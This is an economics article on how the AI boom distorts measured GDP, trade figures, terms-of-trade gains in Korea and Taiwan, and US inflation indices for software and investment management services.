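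An imported server waiting in a warehouse leaves GDP unchanged only if statisticians add it to inventories. Customs records capture imports quickly, while inventory figures come from surveys that the Census Bureau later revises. If a server appears in the import data but not in inventories, GDP is too low in the quarter it arrives and too high in the quarter it is installed.

Annualized growth rates magnify such errors. US GDP is about $8 trillion a quarter, so leaving out $10 billion of servers lowers measured GDP by 0.125% and annualized growth by 0.5 percentage points. If the servers go into service in the next quarter, measured GDP goes from $10 billion too low to $10 billion too high, and growth is overstated by 1 percentage point. In the quarter after that, growth is understated by 0.5 points. The errors cancel over the three quarters, but they mislead an official who looks at one quarter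 at a time.

BEA's method reduces the risk for computers because it uses trade data to estimate investment as well as imports. It can also produce the opposite error if BEA treats a server as installed while a wholesaler still reports it as stock. The size of these mismatches is unclear, but the flows are now big enough for small ones to matter. Trade subtracted 3.3 percentage points from growth in BEA's estimate of 29 October (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*). If a tenth of that amount had no matching entry in investment, inventories or consumption, estimated growth would have been about 0.3 points too low.

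### The price of a computer

Computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell for decades, and they are now rising. In October 2026 the economist Dean Baker put the increase in the third quarter at an annual rate of 13.1%. Combined with the 37.4% real growth of computer investment in BEA's first estimate, this implies that spending in dollars grew at a rate of about 55%, since 1.374 × 1.131 = 1.554. The same spending gives quite different volumes if the true price increase was smaller or larger:

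| True price increase (annual rate) | Real growth in computer investment (annual rate) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 48% |
| 13.1% | 37.4% |
| 20% | 29.5% |

Any current error in the price index could be in either direction. Carpinelli and colleagues say servers containing AI chips are hard to price because costs rise quickly, performance changes greatly between generations, and many purchases take place under confidential long-term contracts. Statisticians overstate the price increase if they miss an improvement in performance, and understate it if they treat a higher price caused by chip scarcity as an improvement in quality.

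The error affects GDP much less than it affects investment. Computer investment is a little over 1% of GDP, so the difference between 37.4% and 48% changes GDP growth by about 0.13 percentage points. GDP growth is off by that full amount only if the price index for imported computers is right. If that index contains the same error as the investment index, the volume of imports is wrong by a similar amount and the two errors largely cancel.

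Software is a bigger risk, because companies spend far more on it and few of the purchases show up as imports. When BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, software led the upward revision to investment. The main reason was a revision to the producer prices that BEA uses to convert software spending into volumes, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). In the BEA release, economy-wide growth in current dollars rose by only 0.6 points, from 5.6% to 6.2%, so about a third of the 0.9-point revision came from lower measured prices. But software covers far more than AI, and the release doesn't separate AI from the rest.

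### AI services that firms buy

AI companies' revenue doesn't add to GDP dollar for dollar, because the AI subscriptions a company buys for its staff count as an intermediate input. If a company spends $1 million on them and its own sales stay the same, the AI provider's value added rises by $1 million, the company's falls by $1 million, and GDP doesn't change. This treatment is correct, because GDP would otherwise count the service twice, once on its own and again in the price of what the company sells.

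The accounts can understate GDP when a company uses cloud computing to create a lasting asset. If an AI company rents $1 billion of computing power to train a model, the rent is part of the cost of research and development, which GDP treats as investment. GDP should rise by $1 billion if the cloud provider produces the service in the United States. But if the AI company records the rent as an ordinary expense, GDP may miss the investment entirely. Goldman Sachs thought in March 2025 that the accounts mostly treat cloud services for AI as intermediate inputs, whereas Morningstar states that they treat spending on AI services as investment. Carpinelli and colleagues say the treatment depends on how companies record the expense. They know of no data on how computing services divide between final and intermediate use, so the size of the error is unknown. The three largest cloud companies had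 revenues of around $350 billion in the year to September 2025. If a tenth of that was unrecorded American investment, measured GDP would be about 0.1% too low.

Data on production by industry can show which industries produced the recorded output but can't reveal output that GDP has missed, because BEA makes the output of all industries add up to GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues calculated higher contributions for the first two quarters of 2025 from industry data (0.5 and 0.7 points) than from investment minus imports (0.3 and 0.6), but for the same reason, the difference doesn't measure an error in GDP.

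### Short-lived chips

Gross domestic product, unlike net domestic product, does not subtract depreciation, the value that buildings and machines lose through wear and obsolescence. The difference matters more for AI than for most investment, because a server may be obsolete within a few years, while a factory building can last for decades. A company with $100 million of servers that last four years has to spend about $25 million a year to keep the same number running. If American firms build the replacement servers, GDP counts the $25 million as output, although the company ends the year with no more servers than it started with.

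Estimated depreciation depends heavily on how long equipment is assumed to last. American companies now buy roughly $400 billion of computing equipment a year. If one year's purchases lose value evenly over four years, they depreciate by $100 billion a year, compared with about $67 billion if they last six years. The difference is about 0.1% of GDP for a single year's purchases, and it grows as companies add more equipment.

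Carpinelli and colleagues think some worries about short-lived chips are overstated, because older chips can move to less demanding work and new data centres earn back their cost in about a year. A $3 million server rack with a four-year life would lose $750,000 in value a year, about a tenth of the lowest annual rent they found quoted in October 2025, $6.6 million. But those rents reflect a shortage of computing power. If competition brought the rent down to $1.5 million, depreciation would equal half of it.

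The gross figure is the right one for judging whether an economy is overheating, because building a replacement server takes as much work as building an additional one. The net figure is a better guide to how much richer the country has become, and therefore to how much spending it can sustain.

### How 1.4% became 0.2%

The official figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 show how far a first estimate can move.

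| Date of figure | Annualized growth, Q4 2025 | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2026 | 1.4% | First estimate |
| 13 March 2026 | 0.7% | Exports, consumer spending, government spending, investment |
| 9 April 2026 | 0.5% | Wholesale inventories |
| 29 October 2026 | 0.2% | Probably the annual update of 30 September |

AI can explain little of the largest cut, in March. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) attributes it to lower figures for items including charges for intellectual property sold abroad, health care, state and local construction, factory building and software. The intellectual property charges don't include Nvidia's chip sales, so that part of the cut is unrelated to the missing design income.

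Software is the only item on the list with an obvious link to AI. MishTalk's *How Much Did AI Spending Contribute to Revised Fourth-Quarter 2025 GDP?*, a blog post comparing BEA's tables, shows that the increase in software investment shrank from $15.0 billion to $8.1 billion. That accounts for roughly 0.1 of the 0.7 points, even if all the software was for AI. The increase in information processing equipment, which includes servers, rose slightly, from $50.4 billion to $51.5 billion.

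The April cut came mainly from new Census Bureau data on wholesalers' inventories, according to BEA's technical notes, reprinted in the trade magazine tEDmag. Those inventories could have included imported AI hardware, but the notes don't specify any products. The last revision is even harder to attribute because BEA planned to introduce new business surveys, tax records, trade data and price indices all at once for the period from early 2021 to early 2026, according to its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026).

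The government shutdown of October and November 2025 explains much of the quarter's weakness, since BEA estimates that the loss of federal employees' work subtracted about one percentage point from growth. The shutdown alone doesn't explain why the growth estimate kept falling.

Annualized rates also make the revision look larger than it was. The drop from 1.4% to 0.2% amounts to about 0.3% of the quarter's output. BEA later revised growth in the first quarter of 2026 up from 1.6% in May to 2.1% in June and 2.5% in September, and growth in the second quarter up from 1.5% in August to 2.2% in September. Average growth over the three quarters from late 2025 to mid-2026 was 1.4% in the figures available at the end of August and 1.6% in those available by the end of October. This average changed far less than any of the first estimates, so it is a safer basis for setting interest rates.

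## How chip prices separate national income from output

American companies import servers and chips from Taiwan, Korea and other countries. In some of these countries, the AI boom has raised income far more than production because their export prices have soared. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, Korea's output grew by a little over 3%, while the purchasing power of the income from that output grew by almost 19%. A central bank could underestimate Korean demand if it looked only at output, or overestimate it if it looked only at income.

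### What US customs data show

US trade data sort goods by ten-digit product codes, none of which is specific to AI. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a large language model to identify the codes that matter for building and running AI infrastructure. The model compared each of 18,364 codes with information about industries and rated its relevance to AI as high, medium or low (Horwich 2026, *Much more than microchips*). It rated 645 codes high, including those for processors and memory, but also cooling equipment, electrical gear and refined copper, whose imports have grown by 150% in value since 2023. Waugh got similar results with other instructions to the model and with a cruder matching method that didn't use a language model.

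Products highly relevant to AI made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Their value had risen by 73% since 2023, compared with about 3% for other goods, though the two groups had grown at the same pace until early 2024. By January 2026, AI-related imports were 111% above their 2023 monthly average, while other imports were 14% below theirs. Taiwan and Mexico each supply about a quarter of the AI-related goods.

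Some of this gap comes from tariffs. At the end of 2025, the effective tariff was 4.5% on AI-related goods and 12.1% on other goods, because exemptions covered 69% of AI-related imports. But the gap opened a year before the 2025 tariff increases, so tariffs can't be the main cause.

The method classifies goods by product code, which doesn't identify the buyer, so copper for an apartment building also counts as AI-related. Waugh also believes that some components cross the Mexican border several times, and each crossing into the United States adds to imports. Both problems affect the level of AI-related trade more than its growth.

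Waugh also calculated that the US goods deficit in 2025 would have been $194 billion, or about 16%, smaller if AI-related imports and exports had grown only as fast as other trade since 2023 (Bove 2026, *The AI boom is single-handedly carrying the U.S. import market*). This is an accounting exercise, and the deficit might not have been that much smaller without the boom. As York and Durante of the Tax Foundation point out, a country's trade balance reflects its overall saving and investment, so Americans might have bought more of other foreign goods instead.

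Summaries of the study disagree about the dollar value of AI-related imports in 2025. Horwich gives $379 billion and Bove $265 billion, but both figures are probably mislabelled. If $379 billion is the total for 2023, growth of 72.6% brings it to $654 billion in 2025. At 2.5%, the growth rate for other goods, it would have reached only $388 billion. The difference of $266 billion is almost exactly Bove's figure, which therefore seems to be the extra imports due to the boom. A total of about $650 billion is 19% of the $3.4 trillion of goods that York and Durante say the United States imported that year. Waugh's 23% is probably based on a smaller total, perhaps one that excludes products of medium relevance.

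All these figures are values, and Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026) notes that the study does not separate prices from volumes. A 73% rise in the value of imports could mean 73% more goods at the same prices, or 20% more goods at prices 44% higher (1.20 × 1.44 ≈ 1.73). For the exporting country, the first case means more factories and shifts, while the second means mostly more profit.

### How much of the export boom is price

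Aldasoro and colleagues find that export volumes have risen, but that higher prices explain a large part of the increase in export value. US export prices for goods with high AI content rose markedly over two years, while prices of other goods fell or hardly changed. They attribute this to AI companies having increased their investment far more than chip producers have. A new chip factory takes years to build, so for now the extra orders mostly push up prices.

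US export prices are indirect evidence for Asia, because the US export mix differs from Korea's or Taiwan's. The best direct evidence comes from Korea's national accounts. Korea is a leading producer of memory chips, which store the data that processors work on. Memory chips from different makers are close substitutes, so their prices swing widely between shortages and gluts.

Korea's exports in October 2026 were worth $115 billion, 93.7% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's central bank raises 2027 growth forecast to 4.1 pct* (2026). Export volume grew by only 1.3% in the second quarter and 2.3% in the third. The October figure measures growth in the dollar value of goods over a year, while the volume figures measure growth in goods and services over single quarters, but these differences cannot plausibly explain such a large gap.

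### How to calculate the trading gain

When export prices rise faster than import prices, a country's terms of trade improve. Real GDP leaves out the extra purchasing power, so statisticians calculate it separately as the trading gain:

trading gain = (X − M) / P − (X / Px − M / Pm)

X and M are exports and imports in current money, Px and Pm are their price indices, and P is a more general price index. The first term measures what the trade balance can buy. The second is the trade balance in volumes, as it enters real GDP. Adding the trading gain to real GDP gives real domestic income.

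Suppose a country produces 100, exports 50 and imports 50. Export prices then rise by 10%, and all volumes and other prices stay the same. With import prices as P, the results are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exports in money | 50 | 55 |
| Imports in money | 50 | 50 |
| GDP in money | 100 | 105 |
| Real GDP | 100 | 100 |
| Trading gain | 0 | 5 |
| Real domestic income | 100 | 105 |
| GDP deflator | 1.00 | 1.05 |
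| Consumer prices | 1.00 | 1.00 |

People in this country can buy about 5% more without working any extra hours. Consumer prices have not changed, but the GDP deflator has risen by 5% because it covers everything the country produces, including goods that only foreigners buy. Anyone who reads the deflator as the local inflation rate will think the economy is overheating.

Statistical offices differ in their choice of P. The choice hardly matters in this example, because using export prices as P gives a gain of 4.5 instead of 5. It matters more when a country has a large trade surplus. If exports were 60 and imports 40, the same price rise would produce a gain of 6 using import prices and 3.6 using export prices.

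Errors in export price indexes affect real domestic income less than real GDP, which makes the income measure useful when chip prices are moving fast. If statisticians underestimate the rise in export prices, they overestimate export volumes and therefore real GDP. They also underestimate the trading gain by the same amount, so the two errors cancel in real domestic income, apart from any effect through P. A faulty price index for memory chips would therefore distort Korea's output figures much more than its income figures.

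The Bank of Korea's real gross domestic income (real GDI) includes the trading gain, but the US series with almost the same name does not. The closest US equivalent is the Bureau of Economic Analysis's command-basis GDP.

### Korea

The Bank of Korea's release of 8 September 2026 covers the second quarter. The table shows how far apart the main measures were. The growth rates are as reported in Money Today's *Second-quarter growth rate at 0.6%... National income rises by 3.1%* (2026), and the bank's inflation forecast is included for comparison.

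| Korea, second quarter of 2026 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Real GDP | +3.7% |
| Real national income | +15.6% |
| GDP in current money | +26.4% |
| GDP deflator | +21.9% |
| Consumer prices (forecast for all of 2026) | +2.7% |

National income is domestic income plus what Koreans earn from abroad, such as interest and dividends, minus what foreigners earn in Korea. The deflator had not risen so fast since 1980.

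The deflator also gives a rough idea of how much chip prices rose. If prices inside Korea rose by about 3%, trade prices must account for the other 19 points. Exports are a little under half of Korean GDP, so export prices must have risen by about 40% relative to import prices. Chips made up only about a quarter of exports before the surge, and cars and ships probably didn't become that much more expensive, so chip prices must have at least doubled.

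Between the first and second quarters of 2026, Korea's trading gain rose from 38.7 trillion to 58.5 trillion won, measured in 2020 prices. Real GDP rose by less than 4 trillion won, and net income from abroad fell by almost 4 trillion. Real national income therefore rose by roughly 20 trillion won, practically all of it from better terms of trade.

Korea had a trading loss in the second quarter of 2025, when its real GDP was 576.8 trillion won and its real domestic income was 566.3 trillion, according to the *Economic Bulletin* of the state-funded Korea Development Institute (KDI). For the second quarter of 2026, KDI puts GDP at 599.4 trillion and income at 654.5 trillion. The loss of about 10 trillion had become a gain of 55 trillion in the first estimate, and the Bank of Korea later raised the gain to 58.5 trillion. These amounts are relative to 2020, when the oil that Korea imports was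 unusually cheap, so the 2025 loss doesn't mean that Korea was selling its chips too cheaply.

The gap widened further in the third quarter, according to the first estimate, released on 27 October. Xinhua's *S. Korea's real GDP grows 1.0 pct on quarter in Q3* (2026) reports that real GDP grew by 1.0% over the quarter and real domestic income by 3.4%. Real domestic income was 18.8% higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth since 1977. Applied to the second-quarter levels, the quarterly growth rates imply a trading gain of more than 70 trillion won, or about 12% of real GDP. Revised figures were due in the second week of December.

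Even 18.8% may understate the gain in what Koreans can buy at home. In the second quarter, national income rose by 26.4% in current money and by 15.6% in real terms, which implies that the prices used for the conversion rose by 9%, about three times consumer inflation. The likely reason is the choice of the price index P. If it includes Korea's own expensive chips, it understates what the trade surplus is worth to someone buying food or clothes. If consumer inflation of about 3% were used instead, real national income would have risen by over 20%.

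The trading gain raises income growth only while the terms of trade keep improving. Real national income grew by 9.2% in the first quarter (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Q1 growth revised up to 1.8%; GNI hits all-time high*) and by 3.1% in the second. If chip prices stopped rising, income growth would fall back towards output growth. If export and import prices returned to where they were a year earlier, Korea would lose about 13% of its real domestic income, but real GDP would not show the loss because factories would be producing as much as before.

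The rise in the deflator also distorts ratios that use nominal GDP. Suppose that household debt grew by 5% in a year when nominal GDP grew by 26.4%. The ratio of debt to GDP would fall by about a sixth, although households owed more and most of the extra GDP was chipmakers' profit. Income per person can mislead in a similar way. *Chip exports drive Korea's Q3 growth to 1%, triple BOK forecast* (Lee, 2026) reports that Korea's finance ministry considers national income of $40,000 per person almost certain for 2026. Much of the rise comes from export prices, and a typical household will have received little of it.

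### Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore

Taiwan is gaining from the same boom, but much more of its gain is in output. Its real GDP was 14.36% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while consumer prices in September were up 2.73%, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan GDP Grows 14.36% as AI Demand Lifts Third-Quarter Output* (2026). Trend's *Taiwans Wirtschaft wächst durch KI-Boom um über 13 Prozent* (2026) reports that on 27 November the government raised its growth forecast for the year from 11.05% to 13.28%, compared with growth of 8.76% in 2025.

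이 (2026) reports in *같은 반도체 호황인데…韓 성장률, 대만에 14분기째 밀렸다* that Korean growth has now trailed Taiwan's for 14 quarters in a row and that the gap has widened to almost 11 percentage points. This is a fair comparison of production, but it shows little about which country has gained more purchasing power. Korea's real domestic income grew faster than Taiwan's real GDP. Taiwan's real domestic income probably also grew faster than its GDP, since Aldasoro and colleagues count Taiwan among the countries whose terms of trade have improved, though they don't say by how much.

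The difference between Taiwan and Korea is probably mostly due to what they make. Taiwan makes advanced processors and assembles servers, and its companies have been shipping far more of both. Korea's memory makers have sold a modestly larger volume at much higher prices. Quality adjustment may also play a part. If a new processor costs twice as much as the old one and does twice the work, statisticians should record twice the volume and no change in price, whereas if an unchanged memory chip doubles in price, they should record only a price rise. Servers and processors change quickly, so more of Taiwan's boom depends on how statisticians judge quality, and its real GDP could be overstated or understated by more than Korea's.

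Export prices have also outpaced import costs in Malaysia and Singapore, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, who give no separate figures for the two. Even a small change in the terms of trade can have a large effect on real income in these countries because trade is so large relative to GDP. Singapore's exports exceed its GDP, which is possible because many of them contain imported goods. If exports are 150% of GDP, a 2% rise in their price, with import prices unchanged, increases real domestic income by about 3%.

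But chip import prices seldom stay unchanged. Malaysian plants package and test many chips that other countries make. If a plant imports a chip for $80 and exports it for $100, and both prices then rise by $10, Malaysia's exports are worth 10% more but the country earns the same $20. An analyst who estimates the gain from export values alone will therefore greatly overstate it for Malaysia and Singapore, and less so for Korea, which produces most of the value of its memory chips at home.

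### The loss for countries that buy the equipment

Countries that import chips have to pay the higher price. If the price of imported equipment rises by 10% in the same economy of 100, while export prices and all volumes stay the same, companies spend 55 on the equipment instead of 50. Imports also rise to 55, which offsets the extra spending in GDP, so GDP remains 100 in money and in volume. Real domestic income falls by about 5. The GDP deflator doesn't change, because the country doesn't produce the goods whose price went up.

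When chip prices rise, the deflator is therefore misleading in both countries. It rises sharply in the exporting country although local prices haven't changed, and stays flat in the importing country although companies there pay more for equipment.

The online annex to the bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues compares the terms of trade of countries with more and less digital infrastructure for AI. Countries with more of it have seen their terms of trade weaken, partly because imported equipment has become more expensive. Energy prices have also risen, and many of the same countries import oil and gas, so the comparison can't show how much of the decline is due to servers.

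The loss to the United States should be small relative to its economy. AI-related imports of about $650 billion are roughly 2% of GDP, so a 10% rise in their price would cost about 0.2% of GDP. Higher prices for American exports of AI-related goods offset some of this. The official figures may also exaggerate the loss, because they leave out Nvidia's exports and therefore the extra money it receives when it raises its prices.

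Who bears the loss also depends on who owns the data centre. If an American cloud company builds one in Malaysia and pays more for the servers, Malaysia's real domestic income falls by the usual formula, but Malaysian households lose nothing directly because the American company bears the extra cost.

### Why the gain may not become spending

Korean household consumption fell by 0.2% in the third quarter of 2026, though economists would normally expect it to surge when real domestic income rises by 18.8%. One quarter of data is weak evidence, and the Bank of Korea's rate rises in July and August may have discouraged some spending. But several other figures also suggest that most of the extra income hasn't reached households.

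The gain went to a few companies. Aldasoro and colleagues report that five firms earned 43% of Korea's export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier. The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research says the gains in Taiwan are also concentrated among AI-related suppliers (EconoTimes, *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand*, 2026).

Within Korea, the extra income went overwhelmingly to profits. Companies' operating surplus rose by 18.5% in the second quarter, its fastest increase since the Bank of Korea began publishing these series in 2010. Total pay rose by 1.9%, its slowest increase over the same period. Foreign investors own a large part of Korea's biggest chipmakers, so some of the profit will eventually leave the country as dividends. Until the companies pay those dividends, Korea's accounts generally count the profit as national income.

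So far Korea has saved much of its windfall. The national saving rate rose by 3.9 percentage points in the second quarter to 45.6%, the highest since records began in 1970. Investment fell to 24.2% of national income, the lowest since 1975. Korea is lending the 21-point difference abroad or buying foreign assets with it. The same pattern appears in the current account, which records trade and income flows with other countries. Its surplus reached $61.5 billion in September, the first monthly surplus above $60 billion, according to Edaily's *10월 경상흑자 규모는…3분기 성장률 잠정치도 공개* (2026).

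Chip prices partly explain Korea's low investment rate. Investment in equipment and intellectual property grew in volume that quarter, but national income at current prices grew much faster, so investment's share of it fell.

Saving can also be a sensible response to high prices that may not last. A household or company that expects chip prices to stay high can spend more every year, while one that expects them to fall again will save most of the extra income. Korean chipmakers have good reason to be cautious because they have been through many booms and busts in memory prices. A central bank also has to judge how long high prices will last, and it can't determine that from the national accounts.

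Some of the windfall may be spent later, because companies pay bonuses, dividends and taxes on their profits months after they earn them, and the government can then spend the taxes. Spending showed signs of rising in the third quarter, when government consumption rose by 1.9% and investment in machinery and other equipment by 4.1%. But chipmaking machines accounted for much of that investment, and imports of such machines also rose, so part of the windfall went to foreign suppliers.

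The windfall can also affect the economy without raising consumer spending. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that large export earnings could feed bubbles in domestic asset prices in some countries. Korean chipmakers deposit their profits in banks, buy bonds or return the money to shareholders, and some of it could then go into shares or housing. Apart from fees, purchases of existing homes and shares are not part of GDP or consumption, so neither figure would show a bubble forming.

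## Errors in the measured prices of software and financial services

The clearest faults in the official data are in US inflation. In the first half of 2026, higher measured prices for consumer software and investment management pushed up the PCE price index, the Fed's target measure. The two categories together make up only about 3% of consumer spending outside food and energy. Economists at the Fed and at several banks doubted that these prices had really risen so fast, and on 30 September BEA changed how it measures both.

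AI affects prices in the two categories in different ways. Data centres compete with households for memory chips, and software companies are adding AI features to their products and charging for them. Investment managers' fees depend on share prices, which the AI boom has helped to raise.

### A 73% rise in software prices

*Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note of 22 May, examines a price index that had fallen by about 5% a year for 25 years. From November 2025 to March 2026, the index rose 20%, an annualized rate of 73%, which was nearly three times the previous record.

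Core PCE prices rose at an annual rate of 4.4% over the same four months, and software accounted for 0.66 percentage points of that. Prices of core goods, meaning goods other than food and energy, rose at a rate of 5.5%, of which software accounted for 2.8 points. Without software, they would still have risen at a rate of 2.7%, compared with a historical average close to zero, so the United States had an inflation problem even if the whole software figure was wrong.

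The category has a weight of 1.2% in core PCE, and 1.2% of 73% is 0.88 points, not 0.66. Simple multiplication overstates the effect of very large price changes on this kind of index, so the Fed economists use the logarithm of the price change:

contribution ≈ weight × ln(1 + inflation rate) = 1.2 × ln(1.731) ≈ 0.66

The four-month window makes the distortion look large. Over 12 months, software added only about 0.1 percentage points to core PCE inflation, because the longer period includes months when software was still getting cheaper. Part of the surge may also be seasonal. The four months span the turn of the year, and producer prices for software (the prices sellers receive) followed a similar pattern in 2023 and 2024 and seemed to slow in April 2026. But a standard seasonal adjustment made little difference, and the consumer index kept climbing in April at much the same pace.

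### Why software counts for more in the PCE index

BEA doesn't collect these prices itself. Until September 2026, it took the CPI's index for computer software and accessories from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and applied it to its own category of the same name. The same price rise therefore entered both inflation measures, but software made up 0.035% of core CPI and 1.2% of core PCE, about 34 times as much. By the formula above, a price surge that added 0.66 points to core PCE inflation added about 0.02 points to core CPI inflation.

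The weights differ so much because BLS asks households what they spend, while BEA starts from what businesses sell. In the 2024 household survey, the average household reported spending $27.52 a year on software, $3.48 on apps and similar downloads, and $3.75 on portable memory, or about $35 in all. BEA uses the 2017 Economic Census, in which businesses estimated how much of their revenue came from households, and updates the result with indicators such as retail sales. BEA's estimate for 2017 was $94.7 billion, or roughly $730 per household.

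The household survey's figure of $35 is probably too low, because respondents easily forget small recurring payments. The BEA figure may be too high, because a business that sells software to an individual can't always tell whether the buyer needs it for work. Manuel Abecasis of Goldman Sachs raised this possibility. The household survey avoids this problem because its instructions exclude business purchases. BEA's category is also broader. About 16% of it is data processing, web hosting and related services, and it may include game subscriptions, which the CPI counts elsewhere.

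Software's contribution to core PCE inflation depends as much on its weight as on its price. If half of the software in BEA's figure were for work, that contribution would fall from 0.66 to 0.33 points, even with no correction to the price index. Barbarino and colleagues mention this problem but consider its size unclear and concentrate on three possible errors in the price.

### Flash drives, subscriptions and AI features

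The first possible error comes from BEA applying a CPI index that includes flash drives and blank discs to a PCE category that includes neither. AI data centres store much of their data on drives made of flash memory, which has become scarce and expensive. The Fed economists found that the 20 best-selling flash drives on several shopping sites cost on average 69% more than in November 2025. This rise is genuine and belongs in the CPI, but not in the PCE category's price index.

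How much this matters depends on the share of such accessories in the CPI index, which BLS does not publish. The household survey suggests 11%. The Fed economists also estimated the share by finding the mix of producer prices for software and storage devices that best matched the index. Data going back to the late 1990s gave 13% for storage, and data since January 2024 gave 30%. The first estimate explains only 1% of the index's movements and the second 35%, so neither is very reliable. The note's main calculation uses 30%.

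Subscriptions create a second difficulty. BLS follows the price of an identical item from month to month. When companies sold software in boxes, the old version became cheaper as soon as a better one came out. The index recorded that discount, so it captured some of the improvement without anyone having to measure it. With a subscription, the company keeps improving the program but there is no old version to discount, so the index records only the fee.

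AI makes software prices even harder to measure because every request to an AI assistant uses the provider's computing power, while the customer usually pays a flat fee. Suppose a subscription to a word processor with an AI assistant rises from $10 to $12 a month, and the typical customer's AI requests rise from 50 to 100. The CPI records a 20% price increase, though part of the extra $2 pays for more use of the service. But a customer who never uses the assistant pays 20% more for the same word processor, which is ordinary inflation for that customer if the company has withdrawn the version without AI.

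Finally, BLS does not explicitly adjust software prices for quality, which would mean removing the part of a price increase that pays for a better product. To get a rough idea of the size of this omission, Barbarino and colleagues compared successive AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on benchmarks, which are standardised tests of tasks such as coding, mathematics and legal work. Scores improved by an average of 39.4% across 117 comparisons over roughly the same four months. The gain ranged from 25% for Google's Gemini models to 57% for OpenAI's GPT models. The Fed economists regard the average as an upper limit on the improvement in consumer software, so they assume that only a quarter or a half of it reached consumers.

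### Testing the adjusted rates

Barbarino and colleagues calculated what inflation would have been under several assumptions. All the rates below are annualized and cover the four months to March 2026.

| Assumption | Software and accessories | Core goods PCE | Core PCE | Contribution of software to core PCE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 73.1% | 5.47% | 4.38% | +0.66 |
| Accessories removed | 52.0% | 4.81% | 4.22% | +0.50 |
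| Accessories removed, 25% of benchmark gains counted as quality | 22.0% | 3.68% | 3.96% | +0.24 |
| Accessories removed, 50% of benchmark gains counted as quality | 1.1% | 2.73% | 3.73% | +0.01 |
| Prices follow their long-run trend | −5.3% | 2.39% | 3.65% | −0.07 |

One paper concludes that between a quarter and well over half of software's contribution to core inflation may be measurement error. The lower estimate comes from removing accessories, and it does not follow from the paper's own figures.

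To estimate the price of accessories, they averaged four products. Flash drives had risen by 69%, Blu-ray discs by 10%, CDs by nothing, and DVDs had fallen by 1%. The average is 19.5% over four months, or 70.6% at an annual rate. That is almost the same as the 73.1% for the whole category, so software must have risen about as fast:

0.30 × 70.6% + 0.70 × 74.3% ≈ 73%

Taking accessories out of this index leaves software, which rose at a rate of 74.3%. The category's inflation rate should therefore go up slightly. The note arrives at 52% by subtracting the accessories' contribution while leaving software at 70% of the index, which gives the other 30% an inflation rate of zero. But the PCE category contains no accessories, so software should take up their share. The scenarios with a quality adjustment contain the same slip. Giving software its full weight changes the results as follows:

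| Assumption | Category inflation in the note | With software at full weight | Contribution in the note (points) | With software at full weight (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessories removed | 52.0% | 74.3% | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| And 25% of benchmark gains | 22.0% | 31.5% | +0.24 | +0.33 |
| And 50% of benchmark gains | 1.1% | 1.6% | +0.01 | +0.02 |

Flash drives may still have distorted the PCE index. The equal weighting of the four products is doubtful, because few households still buy blank discs. If the accessories in the CPI were all flash drives and made up 11% of the index, software prices rose by about 14% over the four months, or 48% at an annual rate, which is close to the note's 52%. If flash drives made up 30%, they would account for the entire rise in the index, and software prices wouldn't have risen at all. The true annual rate for software could thus be anywhere from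 about zero to 74%, depending on what BLS had in its sample.

A second mismatch is easier to correct. The CPI index excludes the hosting and data services that make up 16% of the PCE category, and producer prices for those services have risen by only 1.9% a year since the pandemic. If software rose at 74.3% and these services at 1.9%, the category rose at about 63% and added 0.58 points to core inflation, about an eighth less than the published contribution.

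The larger reductions all depend on the benchmark scores, which are a poor measure of what consumers get for their money. An improvement from 10% to 20% of tasks solved counts as a gain of 100%, and one from 80% to 90% as a gain of 12.5%, although the number of additional tasks solved is the same in both cases. A proper quality adjustment would measure how much more buyers are willing to pay for the better product. The category also includes video games, whose players gain nothing when a model gets better at legal or medical questions.

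The share of the gains that reaches consumers is also an assumption, and small changes in it have large effects. A quarter of 39.4% is just under 10%, or 33% annualized. If consumers received the full 39.4%, software prices would have been falling at a rate of 36%. The note gives no evidence for the share it assumes, and it needs some because that choice can move the estimated rate of price change from 74% to −36%.

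The timing also counts against the quality explanation. AI models improved fast in 2024 and 2025 too, and BLS made no adjustment then either. A long-standing omission can make measured inflation too high every year, but it can't by itself explain why the index suddenly jumped. It could explain the jump if companies had only recently started charging for AI features they used to give away. This is plausible, but the note contains no prices of individual products that would confirm it.

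The last row of the first table assumes that the true price kept falling by 5.3% a year and that the entire gap between this rate and the measured one was error. Barbarino and colleagues offer it as an upper bound, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate. They make a good case that BEA was applying a poorly suited price index to a category with a large weight, but how much this added to inflation remains an open question.

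Miran, the best known of the three, had argued for lower interest rates, and lower measured inflation would have supported his argument. He joined the Fed's Board of Governors in September 2025 from the White House, where he had been President Trump's chief economic adviser. At three meetings that year he voted for rate cuts twice as large as those the committee made. He had left the Board by July 2026. But economists with no record of arguing for lower rates had the same complaint about the index. Abiel Reinhart of JPMorgan told Reuters that the items priced for the CPI "are not conceptually identical to the PCE definition".

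### How rising share prices become inflation

Investment managers usually charge a percentage of the money they manage. Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* explains how this affected the PCE index. A customer with $100,000 and a 1% fee pays $1,000 a year. If share prices lift the portfolio to $120,000, the fee rises to $1,200, although the rate is still 1%. BEA deflated spending on these services with a BLS producer price index that counted the extra $200 as a 20% price increase.

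Miran criticised this treatment in a speech in December 2025. He argued that the $200 should count as volume, because the manager now looks after more money and so the customer is buying more of the service. The $200 could also be counted as a price increase if the customer gets the same advice and the same two meetings a year, since the bill has gone up by 20% for the same work. BEA's new method measures the volume of the service by the hours people work in the industry, and gives a result between the two. The table assumes that those hours rose by 5%.

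| Treatment of a 20% rise in fees | Price | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Old BEA method | +20% | 0% |
| Miran's view | 0% | +20% |
| New BEA method | +14% | +5% |

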